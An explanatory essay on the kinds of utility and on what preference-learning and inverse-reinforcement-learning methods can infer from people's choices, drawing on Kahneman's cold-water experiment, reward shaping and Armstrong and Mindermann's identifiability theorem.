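# Which kind of utility can be learned from people's choices

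## What are the different kinds of utility, and how does a machine infer one from choices?

Utility is a measure of how good an outcome is for a person, but the word has had two meanings. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century English philosopher, used it for pleasure and pain. Later economists used it instead for the weight an option carries in a decision, which an observer infers from what people choose. They dropped Bentham's meaning partly because nobody can observe another person's enjoyment directly. They also reasoned that rational people who want to enjoy themselves will pick what they enjoy, so an observer should be able to learn everything necessary from their choices.

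Machines that learn what people value mostly use the economists' meaning of utility. A route planner may learn from drivers' trips, a robot from a demonstration it copies, and a language model from people's comparisons of its answers. Each fits a numerical score that would explain those choices or judgements. Whether the score tracks how things feel to those people depends on how closely their choices follow their feelings.

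### Five kinds of utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argued that researchers can measure feeling after all, and that it sometimes parts company with choice. Their basic unit is *instant utility*, how good or bad a moment feels while a person is living it. Researchers can ask for it on the spot or look for bodily signs of it. A dental visit or a film has a whole profile of instant utilities, and adding these up over time gives *total utility*, the *experienced utility* of the episode as lived. (Kahneman and his co-authors also use "experienced utility" as an umbrella that takes in later evaluations. The narrower sense keeps feeling apart from memory.)

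*Remembered utility* is the person's overall evaluation of an episode after it ends. *Predicted utility* is the person's belief, before the episode, about how good it will feel. *Decision utility* is the weight an option carries in choice. The notation below is for an option x, which may be an episode, a purchase or a machine's answer to a question.

| Symbol | Kind of utility | Where an observer can look for it |
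|---|---|---|
| e(x) | experienced (total) | reports or bodily measures during x |
| m(x) | remembered | evaluations after x |
| p(x) | predicted | forecasts before x |
| d(x) | decision | choices between x and other options |

The economist Paul Romer suggested an example in which these utilities differ. A man with profound amnesia owns two toasters. The one on the right works normally, but the one on the left gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and quickly pulls back his hand, so it clearly hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he expects nothing unusual from either toaster and is indifferent between them. So p(left) = p(right) and d(left) = d(right), while e(left) is well below e(right). An observer who had only a record of which toaster he used each morning for years would see him use the two about equally often and would have no reason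 to think one of them was faulty.

Few people have amnesia of that kind, but people with ordinary memories also choose avoidable pain under conditions that a laboratory can arrange in an hour.

### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, paid 32 male students at the University of California ten dollars each to put their hands in cold water. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenter, without telling him, let the water warm to about 15°C, which is still unpleasant but, for most people, distinctly less so. Half the students had the short trial first. During each trial, the student used a dial to rate his pain from 0 (no pain) to 14 (intolerable pain), and a computer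 recorded the rating every second. The students expected a third trial, and each chose which of the first two to repeat, but the third trial never took place.

The long trial contains all the pain of the short one and adds more, so students trying to suffer least would have chosen the short one. Yet 22 of the 32 students, or 69 percent, chose the long one. Of the 21 students whose dial readings showed pain falling by two points or more during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. Of the 11 who felt little or no relief as the water warmed, only 5 chose it.

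The sample was small, and the majority for the long trial would be only moderately surprising by chance (p < .05). But in a repeat without the dial, 24 of 37 new students also chose the long trial. This also rules out the possibility that the result arose because constant reporting had drawn attention to the ending.

The students' choices had little to do with how long they thought each trial lasted, although six of the 32 thought the long trial was the shorter one and nine reported no difference. Judged duration had a correlation of .16 with the choice, compared with .80 for the students' comparisons of how much discomfort each trial had caused overall. The students made those comparisons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice already made. The split between the 21 and the 11 avoids that problem because the dial readings came before the choice. The interviews gave little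 support to other explanations. Nobody wanted to prove his toughness, everybody pulled his hand out as soon as he could, and the relief afterwards was stronger after the short trial.

Kahneman and colleagues concluded that the students chose the trial whose memory they disliked less, and called this choice a mistake. One reason was that in related experiments, when people saw two written pain profiles at once, a short one and a longer one that contained it, they almost always picked the short one.

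The pattern fits what psychologists call the *peak-end rule*. Under this rule, remembered utility follows the average of an episode's most intense moment and its final moment, and depends little on how long the episode lasted. For example, the 21 students whose pain fell had a mean reading in the long trial of 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90 seconds. Suppose, for simplicity, that pain stays at 8.5 for the first 60 seconds of either trial and then, in the long trial, falls steadily to 4.4. The extra 30 seconds have a mean pain of 6.45, so they add 30 × 6.45 = 193.5 to the total.

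| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain (points × seconds) | 510 | 703.5 |
| Worst moment | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Final moment | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Peak-end average | 8.5 | 6.45 |

The long trial involves 38 percent more pain than the short one, but under the peak-end rule its remembered pain is 24 percent lower. Since pain counts as negative utility, the long trial has lower experienced utility, e, but higher remembered utility, m. The decision utility, d, inferred from people's choices ranks the trials in the same order as m.

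A simple average of pain over time would also favour the long trial, which averages 7.8 against 8.5 for the short one. We therefore cannot use the cold-water choices to distinguish the peak-end rule from averaging. The choices do show that people neglected duration, which neither rule takes into account.

Hospital patients neglect duration too. In a Toronto study that Kahneman and colleagues describe in *Back to Bentham?*, people undergoing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the whole procedure. The overall rating correlated .67 with the peak-end average and .03 with duration, although duration varied a great deal (mean 23 minutes, standard deviation 13). For 53 patients, an observer estimated the discomfort instead. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates correlated .71 with the patients'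 own later ratings, so reporting discomfort during the procedure did not create the effect.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to a standard colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients in the extended group had less pain in the last few minutes (1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale) and remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). Over the next five years or so, 53 percent of them came back for another colonoscopy, against 48 percent of the others. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, the reason for the examination and its findings.

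This trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water study that people prefer more pain. Mean pain multiplied by mean duration was about 97 in the extended group and 99 in the standard one, so total pain was about equal. Remembered pain also correlated more strongly with average pain (.56) than with the worst moment (.44) or the final minutes (.33) taken separately. Duration again hardly mattered (.10). *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) found the peak-end effect large and robust across many such studies. However, evaluations of whole days seem to follow the average feeling, according to research reviewed in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*.

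### When total utility is a sum over time

Calling the long trial worse assumes that pain can be added up second by second, though someone might object that feelings can't be added. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) make the assumption plausible with the example of a course of painful daily injections. If nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of the extra two, then the suffering in the whole course is the sum of the pain from each injection.

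*Back to Bentham?* gives a more careful answer, a set of conditions under which adding is the only consistent thing to do. The conditions, in plain words, are as follows:

- Neutral time counts for nothing. Attaching a stretch that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total where it was.
- Making a moment feel better never makes the whole worse.
- If one stretch is better than another, putting it in the other's place improves the whole, whatever comes before and after.

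Write u(t) for instant utility at time t. Given these conditions and a technical assumption of continuity, Kahneman and colleagues prove that there is a function v, with v(0) = 0, that never falls as u rises, such that total utility ranks episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

the sum over time of the transformed instant utilities. The function v is there because a person's reports may give only an order. A pain of 8 is worse than a pain of 4, but nothing so far makes it twice as bad. To drop v and add the reports as they stand, one more condition is needed: raising instant utility by the same amount, for the same length of time, in each of two episodes never changes which of them is better. Differences on the scale then have a fixed meaning, and

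e(x) = ∫ u(t) dt.

The figures of 510 and 703.5 rely on that last condition, because they treat the dial as a scale with equal steps. The conclusion that the long trial was worse follows from just the conditions about neutral time and better moments, which together imply that adding a wholly unpleasant stretch can never raise the total.

Some readers will resist the implication that the order of moments doesn't matter. A minute of pleasure counts the same at the start of an episode as at the end, and the same this year as in ten years. Anyone who thinks a good ending makes a holiday better, beyond how its moments felt, will reject the condition about replacing one stretch with another. Kahneman and colleagues answer that instant utility should already include the effects of order. For example, whether a hard walk in the afternoon is more pleasant than a book depends on whether one spent the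 morning playing tennis or at a desk, and this affects the instant utility of the afternoon. Similarly, a safari and the later evenings of slides and stories about it can count as one extended outcome, so a happy memory adds to e(x) when the person enjoys it.

This suggests a possible defence of the students. If the long trial left a less unpleasant memory, recalling it later might make up for the extra 193.5 points of pain. But a minute and a half of cold water seems very unlikely to be recalled often enough for that, and Kahneman and colleagues report that no student mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. A wedding or a difficult birth might well be recalled often enough to change the total.

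The theory in *Back to Bentham?* covers cases where "a separate value judgment" has already picked out experienced utility as a relevant standard. Its axioms specify how to add up feelings but not how much feelings should count, so accepting them doesn't commit anyone to the view that only pleasure and pain matter.

### From choices to a utility function

Machines that learn from behaviour usually work with states, actions and a reward function. A *state* s is the situation a person is in, such as a driver at a certain junction at a certain hour. An *action* a is something the person can do there. A *reward function* r(s, a) assigns a number to taking that action in that state. Actions also affect which state comes next, and the person is assumed to seek a large sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. In *reinforcement learning*, the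 programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for good behaviour. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine is given the behaviour and searches for the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) stresses that the data consist of states, actions and next states, and never include a reward.

The method works on large datasets. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Using these estimates improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent.

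To get from behaviour back to rewards a learner needs a *behavioural model*, an assumed rule that turns a person's rewards and beliefs into choices. "People always take the best option" is too brittle, because a single inconsistent choice would contradict it. Most learners use a softer rule, the *softmax*, under which better options are more likely but never certain:

P(x) = exp(β·d(x)) / Σ exp(β·d(y)),

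where the sum runs over all the options y on offer, x included. The number β sets how reliably choice follows utility. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the choice settles on the option with the highest d.

When choices form a sequence, the value of an action, usually written Q(s, a), replaces d(x). It is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the person expects to follow. Decision utility therefore includes the person's expectations. A driver who wrongly believes that the bridge is closed gives a low Q to the turn that leads there, however much she likes the view.

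The softmax has two justifications. Economists suppose that a person always takes the best option, but that each option's value includes a passing whim that the observer cannot see. If the whims follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the softmax gives exactly the resulting pattern of choices. Machine learning researchers suppose instead that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, measured by its entropy, which leads to the same formula. Kang proves that, when the scales match, no one could distinguish the two accounts from a record of states and actions.

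With only two options the softmax reduces to

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[d(x) − d(y)])).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it is also the two-option logit, a standard tool for analysing consumer choice. *Preference learning*, which means fitting a utility function to comparisons, is usually based on this model. The learner starts with arbitrary scores, calculates how probable they make each observed choice, and adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible. When the options are two answers from a language model, engineers call the fitted score a reward model.

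The same method can be applied to the cold-water choices. Among the 21 students whose pain fell, 17 chose the long trial and 4 the short. Assuming they all had the same utilities, the best fit is β·[d(long) − d(short)] = ln(17/4), about 1.45. For the other 11 students it is ln(5/6), about −0.18. Pooling all 32 students gives ln(22/10), about 0.79, which describes neither group. According to the economics survey, a single score fitted to many people's comparisons depends on who was sampled and how the fitting weights them, so it is not a neutral measure of "human preference".

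Machines often learn from people's choices between whole sequences of events. In the model used in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a person sees two sequences of states and chooses between them according to the difference in their summed rewards. Total utility is the same kind of sum, and the students' choices did not follow it. The two trials share their first 60 seconds, so any difference in summed reward has to come from the last 30. Since 17 of the 21 choices were for the long trial, a learner that assigned a reward of zero to a dry towel would conclude that half a minute in painfully cold water is pleasant.

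### What "identifiable" means

A shortage of data did not cause that error, and data from more students would only make the learner more confident. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines a quantity as *identified* if the assumed model, together with everything one could learn from unlimited data of the given kind, determines it uniquely. If two different values would produce exactly the same data, no amount of data can distinguish them. Identification depends on the model, so a quantity that is identifiable under one set of assumptions may not be under another.

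The softmax makes a good first example. Dividing the probabilities of two options and taking the logarithm gives

ln[P(x)/P(y)] = β·[d(x) − d(y)].

Unlimited choices would fix the left-hand side exactly, but not d(x) itself, because adding 10 to the utility of every option changes no probability. The unit is not fixed either, since doubling every d and halving β leaves the predicted choices the same. Decision utility is therefore identifiable only up to an added constant and a scale factor. For sequences of choices, Rawat and Rust derive the corresponding result that behaviour reveals only differences in Q between actions. A learner must still separate the immediate reward from the expected future value inside each Q, and several reward functions will usually fit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a reward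 function partially identifiable.

How much this matters depends on what the reward function is for. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) counts a model of preference as identifiable if unlimited comparisons would yield some reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. A robot that only has to copy a demonstration needs nothing more, and Skalse and Abate agree that for imitation the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones. They set a stricter standard for anyone who wants to know what a person cares about. In the amnesic's kitchen, a learner could watch forever and establish that d(left) − d(right) is zero, but still learn nothing about e(left).

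## What does a learner recover when it sees only choices?

A learner that fits a softmax to choices estimates only differences in decision utility, d. In the cold-water experiment, 17 of the 21 students whose pain eased during the long trial chose that trial over the short one. If we treat these students as one noisy chooser with β set to 1, d(long) − d(short) is ln(17/4), or about 1.45. But the long trial had lower total utility, since it added about 193.5 point-seconds of pain.

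Twenty-one students give only a loose estimate, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.5, but the whole interval is above zero.

The choices also didn't come from one noisy chooser. Kahneman and colleagues asked each student twice which trial he would repeat, once for the next day and once for later in the session, and replaced the two who gave inconsistent answers. Each remaining student chose the same trial both times, although different students chose different trials. The 1.45 therefore measures how unevenly the group split between the trials, not how strongly any one student preferred the long trial.

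### When decision utility matches another kind

Whether d also measures predicted, remembered or experienced utility depends on assumptions that the choices can't confirm. (In each case the match is only up to a constant and a scale factor.)

For d to equal p, people must choose whatever they expect to feel best and care about nothing else. This is plausible for the cold-water students, who got ten dollars either way and whose choice affected nobody else. It is less plausible for a man who visits his sister in hospital even though he expects to enjoy an evening at home more. His d is higher for the visit, although his p is higher for the evening at home.

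For d to equal m, people must also expect the next episode to feel the way they remember the last one. Kahneman and colleagues think people usually forecast this way, and the close match between the students' choices and their memories fits that view. The assumption doesn't apply to something a person has never tried. It also fails for a swimmer who knows she always forgets how cold the sea is in May and allows for it.

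d equals e only if people choose by expected enjoyment and forecast it correctly. Economists relied on this assumption when they replaced Bentham's utility with their own. If the dial readings are even roughly accurate, the assumption was false for most of the 21 students.

### Constants, shaping and patience

Some ambiguity would remain even if everyone forecast perfectly. The unknown constant and scale factor matter little because neither changes which option is better, but sequences of choices create worse problems.

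Suppose a hiker can climb to a viewpoint or stay at home. At the top, she can look at the view or turn straight back. She discounts rewards by γ = 0.9 per step. Here are two accounts of what she likes:

| | Climbing | Looking at the view | Turning straight back |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the view | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| She likes the climb | 9 | 0 | −10 |

Setting out is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 if she likes the view, and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 if she likes the climb. At the top, looking beats turning back by 10 in both cases. She would therefore behave the same way, and nobody could learn from her choices whether she likes the view or the climb.

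Researchers call this *reward shaping*. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + γ·E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where E[h(s′)] is the average value of h in the state that comes next. The person receives h(s′) in advance and pays it back on leaving that state, so no choice changes. In the example, h is 10 at the top and 0 elsewhere. Skalse and Abate prove that softmax behaviour determines a reward function up to shaping and one other change, which moves reward among the possible results of an action without altering its average.

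Behaviour provides too little information to determine the reward function. With S states and A actions, a reward function has S × A values, but behaviour supplies only S × (A − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves one number per state undetermined, so h can take any value in each state. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the learner sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward function fits any behaviour perfectly, but it only redescribes what the person does.

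The learner can't be sure how patient the hiker is either. If her discount factor were 0.5 and she got 4 from climbing and 10 from the view, setting out would be worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, as before. Rawat and Rust credit Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), among others, with showing that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. Researchers therefore often assume a discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that choices can identify it if people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct and the researcher restricts the rewards in certain ways.

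These ambiguities matter to anyone who wants to know total utility, which adds up moments without discounting them. The hike has a total of 10 if she likes the view, 9 if she likes the climb, and 14 if she is impatient and likes both. An afternoon of music worth 9.5 would be better than the hike only in the second case. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the discount factor changes even slightly, some reward functions that fit the same behaviour equally well are as far apart as their distance measure allows. The same happens if the consequences of actions change.

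It can also help the learner to see choices made after the consequences of actions change. Suppose a landslide closes the trail just below the top, so that anyone who sets out ends up back at the bottom. A hiker who likes the view now has no reason to go, but one who likes the climb will go anyway. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments identifies the rewards up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that a computer can run to check whether two environments differ enough. If there are S states, the test has 2S unknown numbers, one for each state in each environment. Since the rewards are the same in both, every combination of state and action gives an equation linking those unknowns. The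 rewards are identifiable up to a constant exactly when the equations leave a single degree of freedom.

Two people in one environment can serve the same purpose if they have identical rewards and different, known discount factors, but few people have identical tastes. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the rewards if part of the situation, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. The hiker may feel better on sunny days whatever she is doing, but she can't make the sun come out, so this never affects her choices and can't be learned from them.

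Researchers often supply the missing numbers by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction in which the researchers set the reward for giving up the story to zero. If giving up leaves readers restless, the method will attribute pleasure to chapters that brought only relief. The model would fit the data equally well whether the chapters brought pleasure or relief.

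All these results assume unlimited data. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that even when only one utility function fits a person's complete preferences, estimates from larger and larger finite experiments can converge to a different one. For gambles with money prizes, the paper avoids this by assuming that people always prefer more money. The corresponding assumption for pain is that people always prefer less of it, but most of the cold-water students violated that assumption.

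### Enjoyment and error

Now suppose a researcher has somehow resolved all these ambiguities and knows d(x) exactly for every option. To get from there to experienced utility, write

d(x) = e(x) + b(x),

where b(x) is the person's error, the amount by which the option's weight in choice exceeds how good it feels. Any e whatsoever fits the data, because the researcher can set b(x) = d(x) − e(x). With n options there are n known values of d and 2n unknowns, and each new option adds one equation and two more unknowns.

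Here are two accounts of the 1.45. The second counts 100 point-seconds of pain as one unit of utility.

| Account | e(long) − e(short) | b(long) − b(short) | d(long) − d(short) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The students were right | 1.45 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Their memories misled them | −1.94 | 3.39 | 1.45 |

On the first account, the warming water gave the students enough pleasure to make up for the extra half-minute, but the dial did not register it. On the second, the dial was accurate and the students chose wrongly. The rate of 100 point-seconds to one unit is arbitrary, but a different rate would only change the size of the error needed to explain the choice. Most people will find the second account more believable because of the dial readings, which are not choices.

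The error has several possible sources:

b = (d − p) + (p − m) + (m − e).

The term d − p covers everything besides expected enjoyment that affects a choice, such as duty, habit or concern for others. The term p − m is the gap between what a person expects and what they remember, and m − e is the memory error. The man who visits his sister has a large d − p. His b is an error only if enjoyment is the standard, and few people would say he made a mistake.

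The randomness in a softmax can't replace b. If people chose by e with some noise, they would sometimes pick the worse option, but less often than the better one, so no positive value of β produces a majority of 17 to 4 for the more painful trial.

Observing the hiker in more environments doesn't solve this problem the way the landslide did. The landslide was informative because her rewards stayed the same while her options changed, but her errors could easily change along with her options.

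### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this problem is general. They assume the learner already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so there is nothing left to observe. This description of behaviour is the person's *policy*, π.

A *planner*, another name for a behavioural model, is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. A planner F and a reward function R are *compatible* with the person if F(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. The learner has to work out F and R from π.

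The theorem is that for any reward function and any policy π, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any account of what they want.

A machine that acts on the person's behalf can't guarantee low *regret* either, where regret is the gap between the reward it gets for the person and the most it could have got. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

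It is not very surprising that a learner with no assumptions learns nothing. Scientists also face countless theories that fit their data, and they cope by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that writes them both out. They then describe three absurd accounts of a person, each of which fits π perfectly:

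- The person wants nothing. Every reward is 0, and the planner returns π regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do. The reward is −1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

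Each of the three absurd accounts can be written out by a program at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward function. Applying that planner to that reward function gives π, so a program that writes out the pair needs only a short addition to write out π. A few more lines turn π into any of the three accounts.

This relies on a programming language in which the additions are short. Someone could design a language in which the true account of a person is a single symbol and every other account takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann set such languages aside as unreasonable, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what a reasonable language is.

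They also show that any account of a person has a mirror image that predicts the same behaviour. To get it, we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before using them. The program stays almost the same length, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite. Reversing the signs in a softmax means changing the sign of β and of every d together, which leaves every probability unchanged. For the cold-water trials, the reversed account is that students found the long trial worse and tend to choose what they like less. If we trust the dial, this strange account is right about which trial was worse.

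Opposite reward functions can sometimes explain the same choice without a perverse planner. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out that he probably doesn't have that pair. Or perhaps she is in love with him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he does have it. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but calling is sensible in both cases, given what she believes. Watching her play other hands could show which explanation is right, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer who infers a person's motives this way is already making many assumptions about how people think.

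Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. The paper sketches a proof that similar results hold if slow programs count as more complex. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude the three absurd accounts. But a combination of those accounts could still meet this requirement, such as one in which a person wants nothing in some situations and wants to do exactly what they do in the rest.

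Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any sensible account of a person is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account would have to specify why the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the paper's case is weaker, because the arguments for the conjecture are mostly qualitative.

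But the shortest way to generate someone's behaviour can still be a very long account. If behaviour comes from wants, forecasts and memories, the shortest program for π might work by computing them. The sensible account would then be the simplest, and the absurd accounts would be slightly longer. Applied to physics, the conjecture's reasoning would also imply that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws, since a physicist could describe the universe by listing everything that ever happens as its "initial conditions" and adding a law that does nothing, but few people accept that conclusion.

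I think this objection succeeds against the conjecture but not against the mirror image.

The sensible account and its mirror image differ by only two sign changes. Which one is shorter depends on whether the programming language's command for finding a maximum is shorter than its command for finding a minimum, which has nothing to do with the person.

### Why rationality isn't enough

*Choices, situations, and happiness* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) shows that even if people are fully rational, unlimited observations of their choices can't reveal which situations leave them better off.

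Their example is deliberately extreme. A woman would be happiest if a painful early death were her only option. If she can have either death or cake, she is happier choosing cake. Write h(x | X) for her happiness when she chooses x from the menu X. Then

h(death | death only) > h(cake | death or cake) > h(death | death or cake).

She chooses the cake whenever she can, and she is right to, but she would be better off without the option. Asking her to choose between the two menus doesn't reveal this. As long as she can pick the menu with cake, she has a way to avoid death, so she picks that menu and then the cake.

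The general proof is as short as Armstrong and Mindermann's. A rational person picks the option with the highest h on each menu. Whatever she has picked, if we add a large enough constant to her happiness with every option on any one menu Z, none of her choices change, but Z becomes the situation in which she is happiest. The same additive constant seemed harmless in the softmax, but when each menu has its own constant, which menu is best for her depends on those constants. A machine that decides which options to offer people needs to know which menu is best for them, and it can't learn that from their choices.

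Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming *menu independence*, meaning that a person's happiness with an option doesn't depend on what else was available. Choices can provide evidence against this assumption. If people are rational and menu independence holds, adding a third option should never reverse someone's choice between the first two. Experiments have found, however, that the options on offer do affect how people rank them. But even perfectly consistent choices wouldn't establish menu independence, as the example of the woman who always chooses cake shows.

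Common sense settles the case of cake and death, and Kőszegi and Rabin think the usual assumptions are good enough for many purposes. They worry more about choices that affect other people. Someone who always shares when she can may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt and wish that nobody had asked. In experiments, most people would rather receive $11 while a stranger receives $25 than have both receive $10. They may not mind coming out behind, or they may mind a good deal but feel even worse about costing a stranger $15. If they do mind, they would be happier if someone simply gave them and the stranger $10 each, although they would never choose it.

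Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, add that for any theory of mistakes, there is a theory of rational choice that predicts the same choices. Suppose a woman bets on tails whenever a coin has just come up heads three times. She may believe that tails is due, or she may enjoy betting on tails after three heads. Similarly, someone who never gets rid of the sweets in her house may not realise how much they will tempt her, or she may know but find it humiliating to lock them away. She would be happier without the sweets in either case, but only the first involves a mistake.

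They even doubt that any data could show whether a particular choice was a mistake. If a woman picks x when she could have had y, a researcher can compare her happiness with that of someone who was only offered y. But the researcher can't observe how happy she would have been if she had picked y from the same menu.

### Agreement about mistakes

A natural objection is that nobody interprets other people as freely as these models do. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, and Kőszegi and Rabin allow a different constant for every menu. But someone who saw the amnesic gasp and pull back his hand would not seriously wonder whether he enjoyed electric shocks. People agree about many mistakes, so a learner could consider only the behavioural models that people find plausible.

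Even a crude restriction on error makes choices informative. If the difference in error between two options is never more than some number B, then e(x) − e(y) is within B of d(x) − d(y). When people choose x over y 99 times out of 100, the difference in d is about 4.6 (with β set to 1), so a learner that assumes B = 3 can conclude that x really feels better. More careful restrictions, such as assuming that certain errors appear only under certain conditions, can let the learner infer more. Armstrong and Mindermann say their results are "no reason for despair" and are hopeful about this approach.

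But the restriction has to be right, and the choices may not show when it is wrong. From the 17 to 4 split in the cold-water choices, a learner that assumed B = 1 would conclude that the long trial felt better by at least 0.45. According to the dial it felt worse, so the difference in error must have been more than 1.45, which the learner could not have found from the split alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about who is being irrational. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour, and call these *normative assumptions*. So people can often solve the problem in practice, but they need more than observed choices to do it.

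A machine needs a normative assumption before it can learn others from what people say. It could read millions of remarks about foolish purchases and wasted evenings, and nobody would have to write the other assumptions out by hand. But making a remark is also a kind of behaviour, and the person who wants nothing would make all the same remarks, because their planner reproduces everything they do. To treat the remarks as evidence about what is good for people, the machine must already make the mild normative assumption that people tend to mean what they say and to be right about it.

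People also agree less in some areas than in others. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Miller (1984), who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky (1974), who asked people about a well-known puzzle involving gambles. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A learner that relied on common opinion would have clear guidance about faulty toasters but much less about investments or insurance.

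Most people would probably agree that the students in the cold-water experiment chose badly. Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the long trial a mistake partly because they doubt that a student who had just finished 60 seconds would turn down a dry towel to keep his hand in the slowly warming water. One student, after comparing the lengths of the two trials, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." These are good reasons to call the choice a mistake, but accepting them means assuming that what a student would do at the 60-second mark, or what he thinks on reflection, is a better guide to his interests than the choice he made from memory.

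## Which patterns of choice expose a forecasting or memory error?

The cold-water students chose from memory, and would probably have chosen differently at the 60-second mark. Researchers can often observe both choices made from memory and choices made during the experience. If a person ranks two outcomes one way on Monday and the opposite way on Friday, and neither the outcomes nor their worth to her has changed, researchers can conclude that she was wrong at least once without asking her how either outcome felt.

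Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies because, whatever she wants, some planner reproduces the reversal. The reversal counts as an error only if each outcome was worth the same to her on both days. This assumption is much weaker than one about which outcome is better.

### Projection bias

People often choose for a future in which their tastes will be different, as when they shop for food while hungry. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They call this *projection bias*. Write u(c, s) for the utility of consuming c in state s, where s might be how hungry the person is. Someone who is now in state s′ predicts that consuming c in a future state s will be worth

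p(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)·u(c, s) + α·u(c, s′).

The number α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 she forecasts her future tastes perfectly, and at α = 1 she expects them to be the same as her present ones.

For example, a woman will pay up to $10 for a snack when she is hungry and $2 when she has just eaten. While hungry, she is offered a snack to eat straight after lunch tomorrow, and she will pay up to $6 for it. If α is the weight she gives to her current valuation, then 6 = (1 − α)·2 + α·10, so α = 0.5. If the snack costs $5, she will buy it, but it will be worth only $2 to her tomorrow.

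The same α also predicts that just after lunch she should pay 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = $6 for a snack to eat when she is hungry tomorrow. If she offers $9 instead, α would have to be 0.125 in that direction, so the simple model, which uses one α for both directions, is wrong about her. Loewenstein and his co-authors accept that the model is too rigid for general use. It can't describe someone who foresees hunger well when full but can't imagine being full when hungry. It also can't describe people who mispredict the direction in which their feelings will change, as they seem to with noise, which they expect to get used to but often find more and more irritating.

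The example uses money to give choices made while hungry and choices made while full a common unit. Each set of choices determines the utilities of different foods only up to a constant and a scale factor, so the two sets of utilities can't be compared directly. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, suggest measuring both against something whose value doesn't depend on hunger, such as retirement savings.

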